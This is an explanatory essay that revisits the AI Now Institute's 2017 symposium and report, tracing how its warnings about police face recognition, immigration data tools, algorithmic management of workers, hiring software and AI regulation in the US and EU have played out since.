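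A score can be unfair even when its formula is public. The US Justice Department publishes the factors and points used in PATTERN, a tool that helps determine which federal prisoners can qualify for early release. The ACLU's Cody Venzke told the 2025 summit that the tool discriminated against racial minorities. But critics can at least work out where the racial differences in scores come from, which they couldn't do if the formula were secret.

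### What the rights panel argued

Very little of the panel's argument survives in writing. Vecchione and PBS report nothing that Sendhil Mullainathan and Genevieve Bell said, though their talks are on video. Mullainathan's research on bail suggests he was more optimistic about algorithms than the founders were, but it isn't evidence of what he told the audience.

The ACLU published a post adapted from another presentation on rights. The speaker called the moment auspicious because there was still time to influence the law, and because Donald Trump's presidency was a "democratic stress test" that had got everyone's attention. The second reason suggests that a useful way to judge a surveillance system is to consider what a later, less trusted government could do with it.

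### Four surveillance examples, and what became of them

**Face recognition networks.** According to the talk, more than half of American adults were in a law enforcement database, and most of them had never committed a crime. The figure comes from *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), which estimated that police face recognition networks covered over 117 million adults, about one in two. Many of the pictures were driver's licence photographs that the police could search, so "stored in a law enforcement database" was slightly wrong. The figure now understates the reach of police face recognition, since Clearview AI sells police searches of billions of images from the web.

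The founders' worry about due process proved justified. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software matched security footage with his expired driver's licence photograph. In *AI poses threats of discrimination and violations of civil liberties, ACLU says* (Gross, 2025), ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler explained that such programs look for similar faces and are not designed to identify anyone. Larger databases produce more false matches. If a program wrongly matches one face in a million, a search of 50 million photographs will return about 50 wrong people, and the culprit may not be in the database.

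Wessler said that almost all the known wrongful arrests were of black people. Under Detroit's settlement with Williams, the city's police may not seek an arrest warrant on a face recognition result alone, or go straight from a result to asking a witness to identify the suspect. The settlement does not bind other cities, and Gross describes regulation as proceeding state by state.

**Palantir and immigration enforcement.** Crawford and Whittaker said that Palantir, a data analytics company, was building a "machine learning platform" for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that could drive mass deportation. The 2017 report describes a more ordinary product, Investigative Case Management, which let agents search previously separate databases on people's schooling, family, phone records, immigration history and home addresses. Its power came more from combining these records than from machine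 learning.

Later events have supported the warning itself. In 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help select people for deportation and track who had left. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that agents were using another Palantir tool to map potential targets and estimate how likely they were to be at a given address. The Obama administration ordered the original system in 2014, so this is also the clearest example of a tool passing from one government to another with different aims.

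Axon, formerly Taser, makes stun weapons and police body cameras. According to the talk, it was working to add real-time face recognition to the cameras and claimed to "anticipate crime before it happens". The article cited in the 2017 report quotes a vaguer aim, "to anticipate criminal activity". Axon held 5.2 petabytes of camera data, which its chief executive, Rick Smith, called one of the "richest treasure troves" for machine learning.

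In 2019 Axon announced that it would not put face matching on its cameras for the time being, on the advice of an ethics board it had set up. For several years the founders' prediction looked wrong. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that checked faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people. The prediction now seems to have been early, although checking faces against a list of that size is far from identifying everyone who meets an officer.

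The founders said that a robot officer had reported for duty in Dubai and that robots would make up 25% of the force by 2030 "if all goes according to plan". Dubai had set that target, but the robot was mostly a mobile touchscreen for reporting crimes and paying fines. Dubai has since opened police stations without staff and shown off self-driving patrol vehicles, but there is little sign that robots will soon make up a quarter of its force. This was the weakest of the four examples because it relied on a publicity target.

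### Why the organisers saw a governance gap

No serving White House officials attended the symposium. The founders said that the OSTP, the White House science office, was no longer actively working on AI. PBS found that the office had no director or chief technology officer and that most of its staff who knew about AI had left. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had said that AI would not greatly affect jobs for 50 to 100 years and that it was "not even on my radar screen". Experts who contributed to a 2016 government report had expected significant changes within 10 to 20 years.

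The gap was mainly in the White House. Trump had renewed the charter of the council that coordinates science policy between agencies, and its subcommittee on AI continued. Congress and the Department of Transportation were working on driverless cars. Senator Maria Cantwell was working with Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, on a proposal for a federal advisory committee on AI. The White House returned to the subject with an executive order in 2019. Michael Kratsios, the only political appointee at the OSTP in 2017, became its director in 2025.

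### The proposals of 2017

| Proposal | Who made it | Made at the symposium? |
|---|---|---|
| A government checklist for judging AI tools | Nicole Wong | Unclear |
| Government and civil society should define which choices people make and which machines make | Terrell McSweeny | Yes |
| The private sector "will need to step up" | Vanita Gupta | Yes |
| No single AI law; find out which legal assumptions AI breaks | Ryan Calo | Probably not; he seems to have told PBS |
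| A National Algorithm Safety Board | Ben Shneiderman, computer scientist | No; the founders reported it |

Shneiderman proposed a board to monitor and assess the safety of algorithms used in society. He made the proposal in a lecture for the Alan Turing Institute in London, although the founders said he had spoken at the ACM Turing Awards. The obvious model is the independent American board that investigates plane crashes. The proposed board's strength would be that it neither builds nor buys the systems it examines.

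On consent, Wong asked, "How am I supposed to give you notice," when a company doesn't yet know what it wants the data for? If people cannot meaningfully agree in advance, someone has to judge the later uses on their behalf, which is why a checklist might be needed.

Calo worried that a government without its own experts might take industry's word and act too quickly, or refuse a useful product because it can't tell whether it is safe. He was also cautious about Gupta's alternative, because industries have often written ethical rules that were later struck down as anticompetitive. Felten wanted rules that set a required level of performance and leave the choice of technology open, as car safety rules do when they specify the crash a bumper must survive.

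Three of the 2017 report's recommendations concern who should govern AI systems. Recommendation 7 called for strong standards for auditing AI systems in use, with public accountability for how those standards are developed. Recommendation 9 was that the AI industry should hire experts from outside computer science and engineering and give them power over decisions. Recommendation 10 called for oversight of ethical codes. Campolo and colleagues complained that these codes relied on industry to adopt them voluntarily and that nobody tracked whether companies followed them.

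Later evidence supports that complaint. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave students and professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Those told to consider the code of the ACM, the main American computing society, answered no differently from the rest.

Axon's ethics board shows why AI Now insisted on decision-making power in recommendation 9. The board's outside experts persuaded the company to hold back face recognition in 2019. In 2022, a majority opposed a plan for drones armed with Tasers. Smith announced the plan anyway, and nine members resigned. Axon then paused the project, so the board had some influence even though it had no veto.

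### The law since 2017

In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act, a single law on AI of the kind Calo had thought impossible, though it regulates mainly by use, as he might have preferred. It bans some uses outright, which is the closest any large jurisdiction has come to drawing McSweeny's line. Since February 2025 nobody in the EU may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, or to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web. Police may use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim.

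Other sensitive uses, including risk scores for reoffending and many systems in schools, welfare and border control, count as "high-risk". Their makers must test and document them, and many public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using them. A person may ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on such a system. These rules go a long way towards recommendation 1, but they mostly let regulators, rather than the public, see how the systems work. Police and migration authorities register their systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

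The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind, partly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Recommendation 7 had called such standards "urgently needed" eight years earlier.

Congress has passed no comparable law. The nearest American equivalent to recommendation 1 is a set of instructions from the Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies. The Biden administration's 2024 version, which the ACLU had worked on with the office, required agencies to test AI that affects people's rights and to stop using it if it didn't meet minimum standards. The Trump administration replaced that version in April 2025 but kept much of it. Agencies must still test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, and offer people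 a way to appeal. However, officials can waive the rules, and a president can withdraw them at any time. The rules also don't cover national security systems or bind the school districts, state courts and local police that appear in most of the cases above.

Under Colorado's 2024 law, as passed, people refused a job, a loan or a public service by an AI system would have been given the reasons, a chance to correct the data and usually an appeal to a human. These rights are close to those the Houston teachers wanted, and the law would have applied to private companies too. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Venzke praised Colorado's efforts but thought the law could be "significantly improved". The ACLU wants Congress to set minimum protections that states can build on. An executive order of December 2025 criticised Colorado's law by name and directed the Justice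 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

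## Labor: replacing workers and managing them

The Houston teachers could claim due process because their employer was a public body. That constitutional right does not apply to private companies, where most people work. If software treats these workers unfairly, their protection depends mainly on employment law and their bargaining power.

Software can replace workers, or it can hire, direct, monitor, evaluate or dismiss them, which is called algorithmic management. In their opening talk, Crawford and Whittaker said the story of AI and labor was "much more complicated" than finding humans and replacing them with robots. As an example of replacement, they said Amazon was working to automate everything from forklifts to trucking just as low-wage workers were campaigning for better pay. They didn't say what this would mean for labor rights, but an employer could plausibly use the prospect of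 automation to resist a pay claim before installing any robots.

### Why the organisers thought management was neglected

Campolo and colleagues wrote in the 2017 report that the popular media had focused on mass job loss, while the effect of AI on workplace power was "underexplored". Employers were already using machine learning to hire and manage people, who often did not know how it tracked them or why they had lost a job. Software could also take the place of bargaining, because a company can change a rule in its app without negotiating with anyone.

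Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had already used the term "algorithmic management" in 2015, but the subject received less attention than job loss. The symposium's record shows the same imbalance. In her account of the workshop, Vecchione mentions a debate about countering economic displacement but nothing about how software manages people.

Karen Levy's talk, "Working With and Against AI", may have been an exception, judging by her research on truck drivers. In a later talk, *RoboTruckers*, she described systems that jolt a driver's seat and alert the dispatcher, or even the driver's family, when the driver stops paying attention. She argued that these systems were intruding on truckers' work and bodies more than displacing them. Displacement has since become a more immediate threat, because the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with driverless trucks in 2025.

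### How many jobs could machines take?

The 2017 report cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 60% of occupations could have about a third of their activities automated. Its summary restates this as a third of tasks "for the majority of workers", which does not follow, because those occupations could employ fewer than half of all workers. McKinsey's later wording, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What the future of work will mean for jobs, skills, and wages*, was "at least one-third". McKinsey also estimated that machines could do about half of all paid activities worldwide, so the summary may well be true.

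These estimates measured what was technically feasible. They don't show how many jobs will disappear, because automation also has to cost a company less than wages. McKinsey thought that fewer than 5% of occupations could be automated completely.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2017), instead tried to measure jobs already lost. They knew how many industrial robots each industry had installed but not where, so they estimated the exposure to robots of each of 722 local job markets in the United States. They multiplied each industry's share of local workers by the number of robots the industry had added per thousand workers, and added up the results. If a fifth of an area's workers were in an industry that added ten robots per thousand workers, and no other industry there added any, the area's exposure was two robots per thousand workers.

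Acemoglu and Restrepo then checked whether employment had grown more slowly in the more exposed areas. An American industry might buy robots because it is already in trouble, so they used only the part of the increase in robots that they could predict from robot use in the same European industries. They estimated that each robot had reduced national employment by between 3 and 5.6 jobs, depending on their assumptions. American industries added about 120,000 robots between 1990 and 2007, which implies a loss of between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs.

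Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, objected in *The Zombie Robot Argument Lurches On* (2017). As Campolo and colleagues summarise it, they argued that the estimates were local, and that press reports had distorted them and ignored gains in productivity. Comparing areas can show that a car-making town did worse than other places, but not directly that the whole country lost jobs, because cheaper cars leave people everywhere with more to spend. Acemoglu and Restrepo had used a model to allow for this, so the national figure depends on how good the model is. The figure is also small, since even 670,000 jobs over 17 years is about 40,000 a year in a workforce of well over 100 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo's final version, published in 2020, put the loss at about 400,000 jobs, near the bottom of the original range.

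A count of lost jobs can also leave out work that has moved. At the 2016 symposium, Lilly Irani argued in *White House / NYU AINow Summit talk* that automation displaces labor rather than replacing it, since people help computers learn to recognise text and images. The 2017 report gives the example of Facebook, which was hiring 3,000 people to check videos for violence and hate speech. Companies often send such work to countries with very low wages.

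### What generative AI has done to employment

Robots mostly do physical work, so these studies provide little evidence about programs that write text and code. The 2017 report called for better data and cited the economist Robert Seamans on the need for figures from individual companies. Payroll records now provide some of those figures.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies cut back, which might explain the fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared workers within the same company, which cancels out shocks that hit all of a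 company's staff equally but not one that mainly hit junior programmers.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1% two years after ChatGPT's release. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but some sign that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

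These results are compatible. If companies mainly stop recruiting beginners, few existing workers lose their jobs and the average hardly changes. The evidence seems to show that AI had begun to make it harder to start some careers but had not yet caused mass unemployment. But the data predate the far more capable models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to the effects of those models.

The 2017 report also discussed a universal basic income as a response to job loss. Ontario had begun a trial with 4,000 people that paid a single person up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of any earnings. A new provincial government cancelled it in 2018. The start-up incubator Y Combinator's pilot in Oakland led to a much larger American study, in which 1,000 people received $1,000 a month for three years. Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison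 group. Campolo and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that a trial with a limited number of people can't show what would happen if everyone received the money.

### How Uber manages its drivers

Uber was the organisers' main example of algorithmic management. Its app gave drivers about 15 seconds to accept a ride without seeing the destination. Some of these rides were short and unprofitable for the driver, but Uber benefited because nearly every passenger got a car quickly.

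The report took this account from *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), for which Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark studied drivers' online forums for nine months and interviewed seven drivers. These methods were good for learning how the app worked for drivers, but they can't show how common a complaint was, since people with grievances are probably more likely to post.

Uber also wanted drivers on the road when demand was low. Economists had found that New York taxi drivers tended to set a daily earnings target and go home once they reached it. A driver who wants $200 works ten hours at $20 an hour but only eight at $25. According to the report, Uber found that its own drivers soon gave up such targets and worked when demand was high. This made sense for them but left fewer cars at quiet times. So when Uber wanted drivers to keep driving, it messaged them to say how close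 they were to an earnings target.

The founders told the audience that Uber was nudging drivers "into working longer hours". Neither the talk nor the report gives a figure for how much longer drivers worked, so the case is better evidence of Uber's aim than of its results.

Uber told The New York Times, which had revealed the messages, that any driver could stop work with a tap on the screen. Hiding destinations was also defensible because it kept drivers from turning down passengers bound for poor or remote neighbourhoods. Drivers seem to value choosing their own hours. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would have from less flexible ones, though one of the four economists worked for Uber.

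Campolo and colleagues argued that Uber's platform could not be neutral. Uber designed it and could change it at will, so the app settled conflicts of interest in Uber's favour without bargaining. It's hard to call a company neutral when it writes the rules. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it held that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, partly because Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who declined too many rides. But Uber's control doesn't mean that every rule harms drivers. Uber needs them and competes for them with other apps, and since 2022 it has shown many American drivers the destination and the pay before they accept a ride.

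That change made pay harder to check, because offers no longer follow a fixed rate per mile and minute. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Binns, Stein and colleagues, tested the effect of a similar change in Britain. It used records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, obtained through the drivers' legal right to their own data. After Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and most of the drivers earned less per hour. Uber disputed the figures. The drivers were volunteers, so the sample may not be typical, but the records are much stronger evidence than forum posts.

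The AI Now Institute has kept working on the subject. Its senior fellow Katie Wells testified to a congressional subcommittee on worker protection in June 2026 and co-wrote an essay on algorithmic wages that September. Uber's drivers now face replacement too, as Waymo's driverless taxis take business in some cities. Wells told Business Insider that missing data made the effect on drivers hard to measure.

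### Monitoring at work

Software also evaluated office workers, who had less reason than Uber drivers to suspect it. The 2017 report describes a program from the company Veriato that recorded browsing, email and chat and took regular screenshots. It looked for unusual behaviour and could warn the employee. It also scored the tone of messages, treating negative language as a sign that someone might be unproductive or about to leave. Workday, which sells personnel software, gave each employee a risk score based on 60 factors. The report doesn't specify the risk, but the product predicted who would quit. An employer could use that prediction to offer someone a raise or to pass them over.

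Monitoring software may not even help employers much. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found that monitoring had essentially no relationship with performance and was associated with slightly more stress.

Shops and restaurants used software to predict customer numbers and call in staff at short notice. This saved money on wages but left workers unable to plan childcare or a second job. There is good evidence that a different design can serve both employers and workers. In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018), researchers led by Joan Williams had some Gap stores adopt more stable schedules, and median sales rose by 7%. That fits advice from Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, quoted in the 2017 report, that managers should ask employees about their concerns because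 an algorithm can miss details of the situation.

Algorithmic management is now common, and the organisers were right that it deserved more attention. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 companies in six countries. About 90% of the American companies used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, though the survey counted simple software as well as AI.

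### Hiring software and the 80% forecast

The founders told their audience that 80% of US companies would use AI for recruiting and hiring within five years. The forecast came from research presented by Garry Mathiason of Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers.

Mathiason's forecast was almost certainly wrong. In a 2022 survey by SHRM, the main American association of personnel managers, about a quarter of organisations used automation or AI for any personnel task, and 79% of those used it for hiring, or about 20% of all organisations. By 2025 the share using AI in personnel work had reached 43%, still far short of the forecast. The head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said in 2023 that some 83% of employers used an automated tool in hiring, which seems to support Mathiason, but that figure could include programs that merely search CVs for keywords.

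Crawford and Whittaker asked how anyone would check such systems for bias or error. A lawsuit against Workday may partly answer this. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and received no offers. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers, not Workday, decide whom to hire.

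In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring task to the software, so Workday could be liable as their agent. Otherwise a company might escape discrimination law by having a vendor reject applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

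Some hiring software helps applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. Humans made every final decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and more of the new staff stayed for at least a month. The test did not cover the kind of software Mobley complained about, which rejects people before anyone speaks to them.

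### Recommendation 4 and the law

Recommendation 4 called for more research and policy on AI in workplace management, including hiring, to complement the work on AI replacing workers. It highlighted bias in hiring and promotion and the manipulation of workers' behaviour. By February 2019 Data & Society, a research institute in New York, had published an overview of algorithmic management across several industries.

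Policy had further to go. Crawford had co-written a study with Ifeoma Ajunwa and Jason Schultz, *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (2017), that found very few limits on monitoring in American law. States and cities have since added some:

- **Schedules.** Oregon's law of 2017 required large employers in retail, hospitality and food service to give a week's notice of shifts, later raised to two weeks.
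- **Quotas.** Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent meal or toilet breaks.
- **Hiring.** New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers about its use.

The New York law shows how easily such a rule can fail. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to fall under the law, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. California's legislature passed a broader bill that would have required human review of some automated dismissals, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025.

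The European Union has gone furthest with its Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's. If the facts show that a platform controls them, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must explain how their automated systems assign work and set pay, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Platforms may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is off duty.

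Office staff get less protection. The EU's AI Act treats software for hiring and managing workers as high-risk, and since February 2025 it has banned most systems that infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text, so an employer could still score the tone of emails as Veriato did, subject to data protection law.
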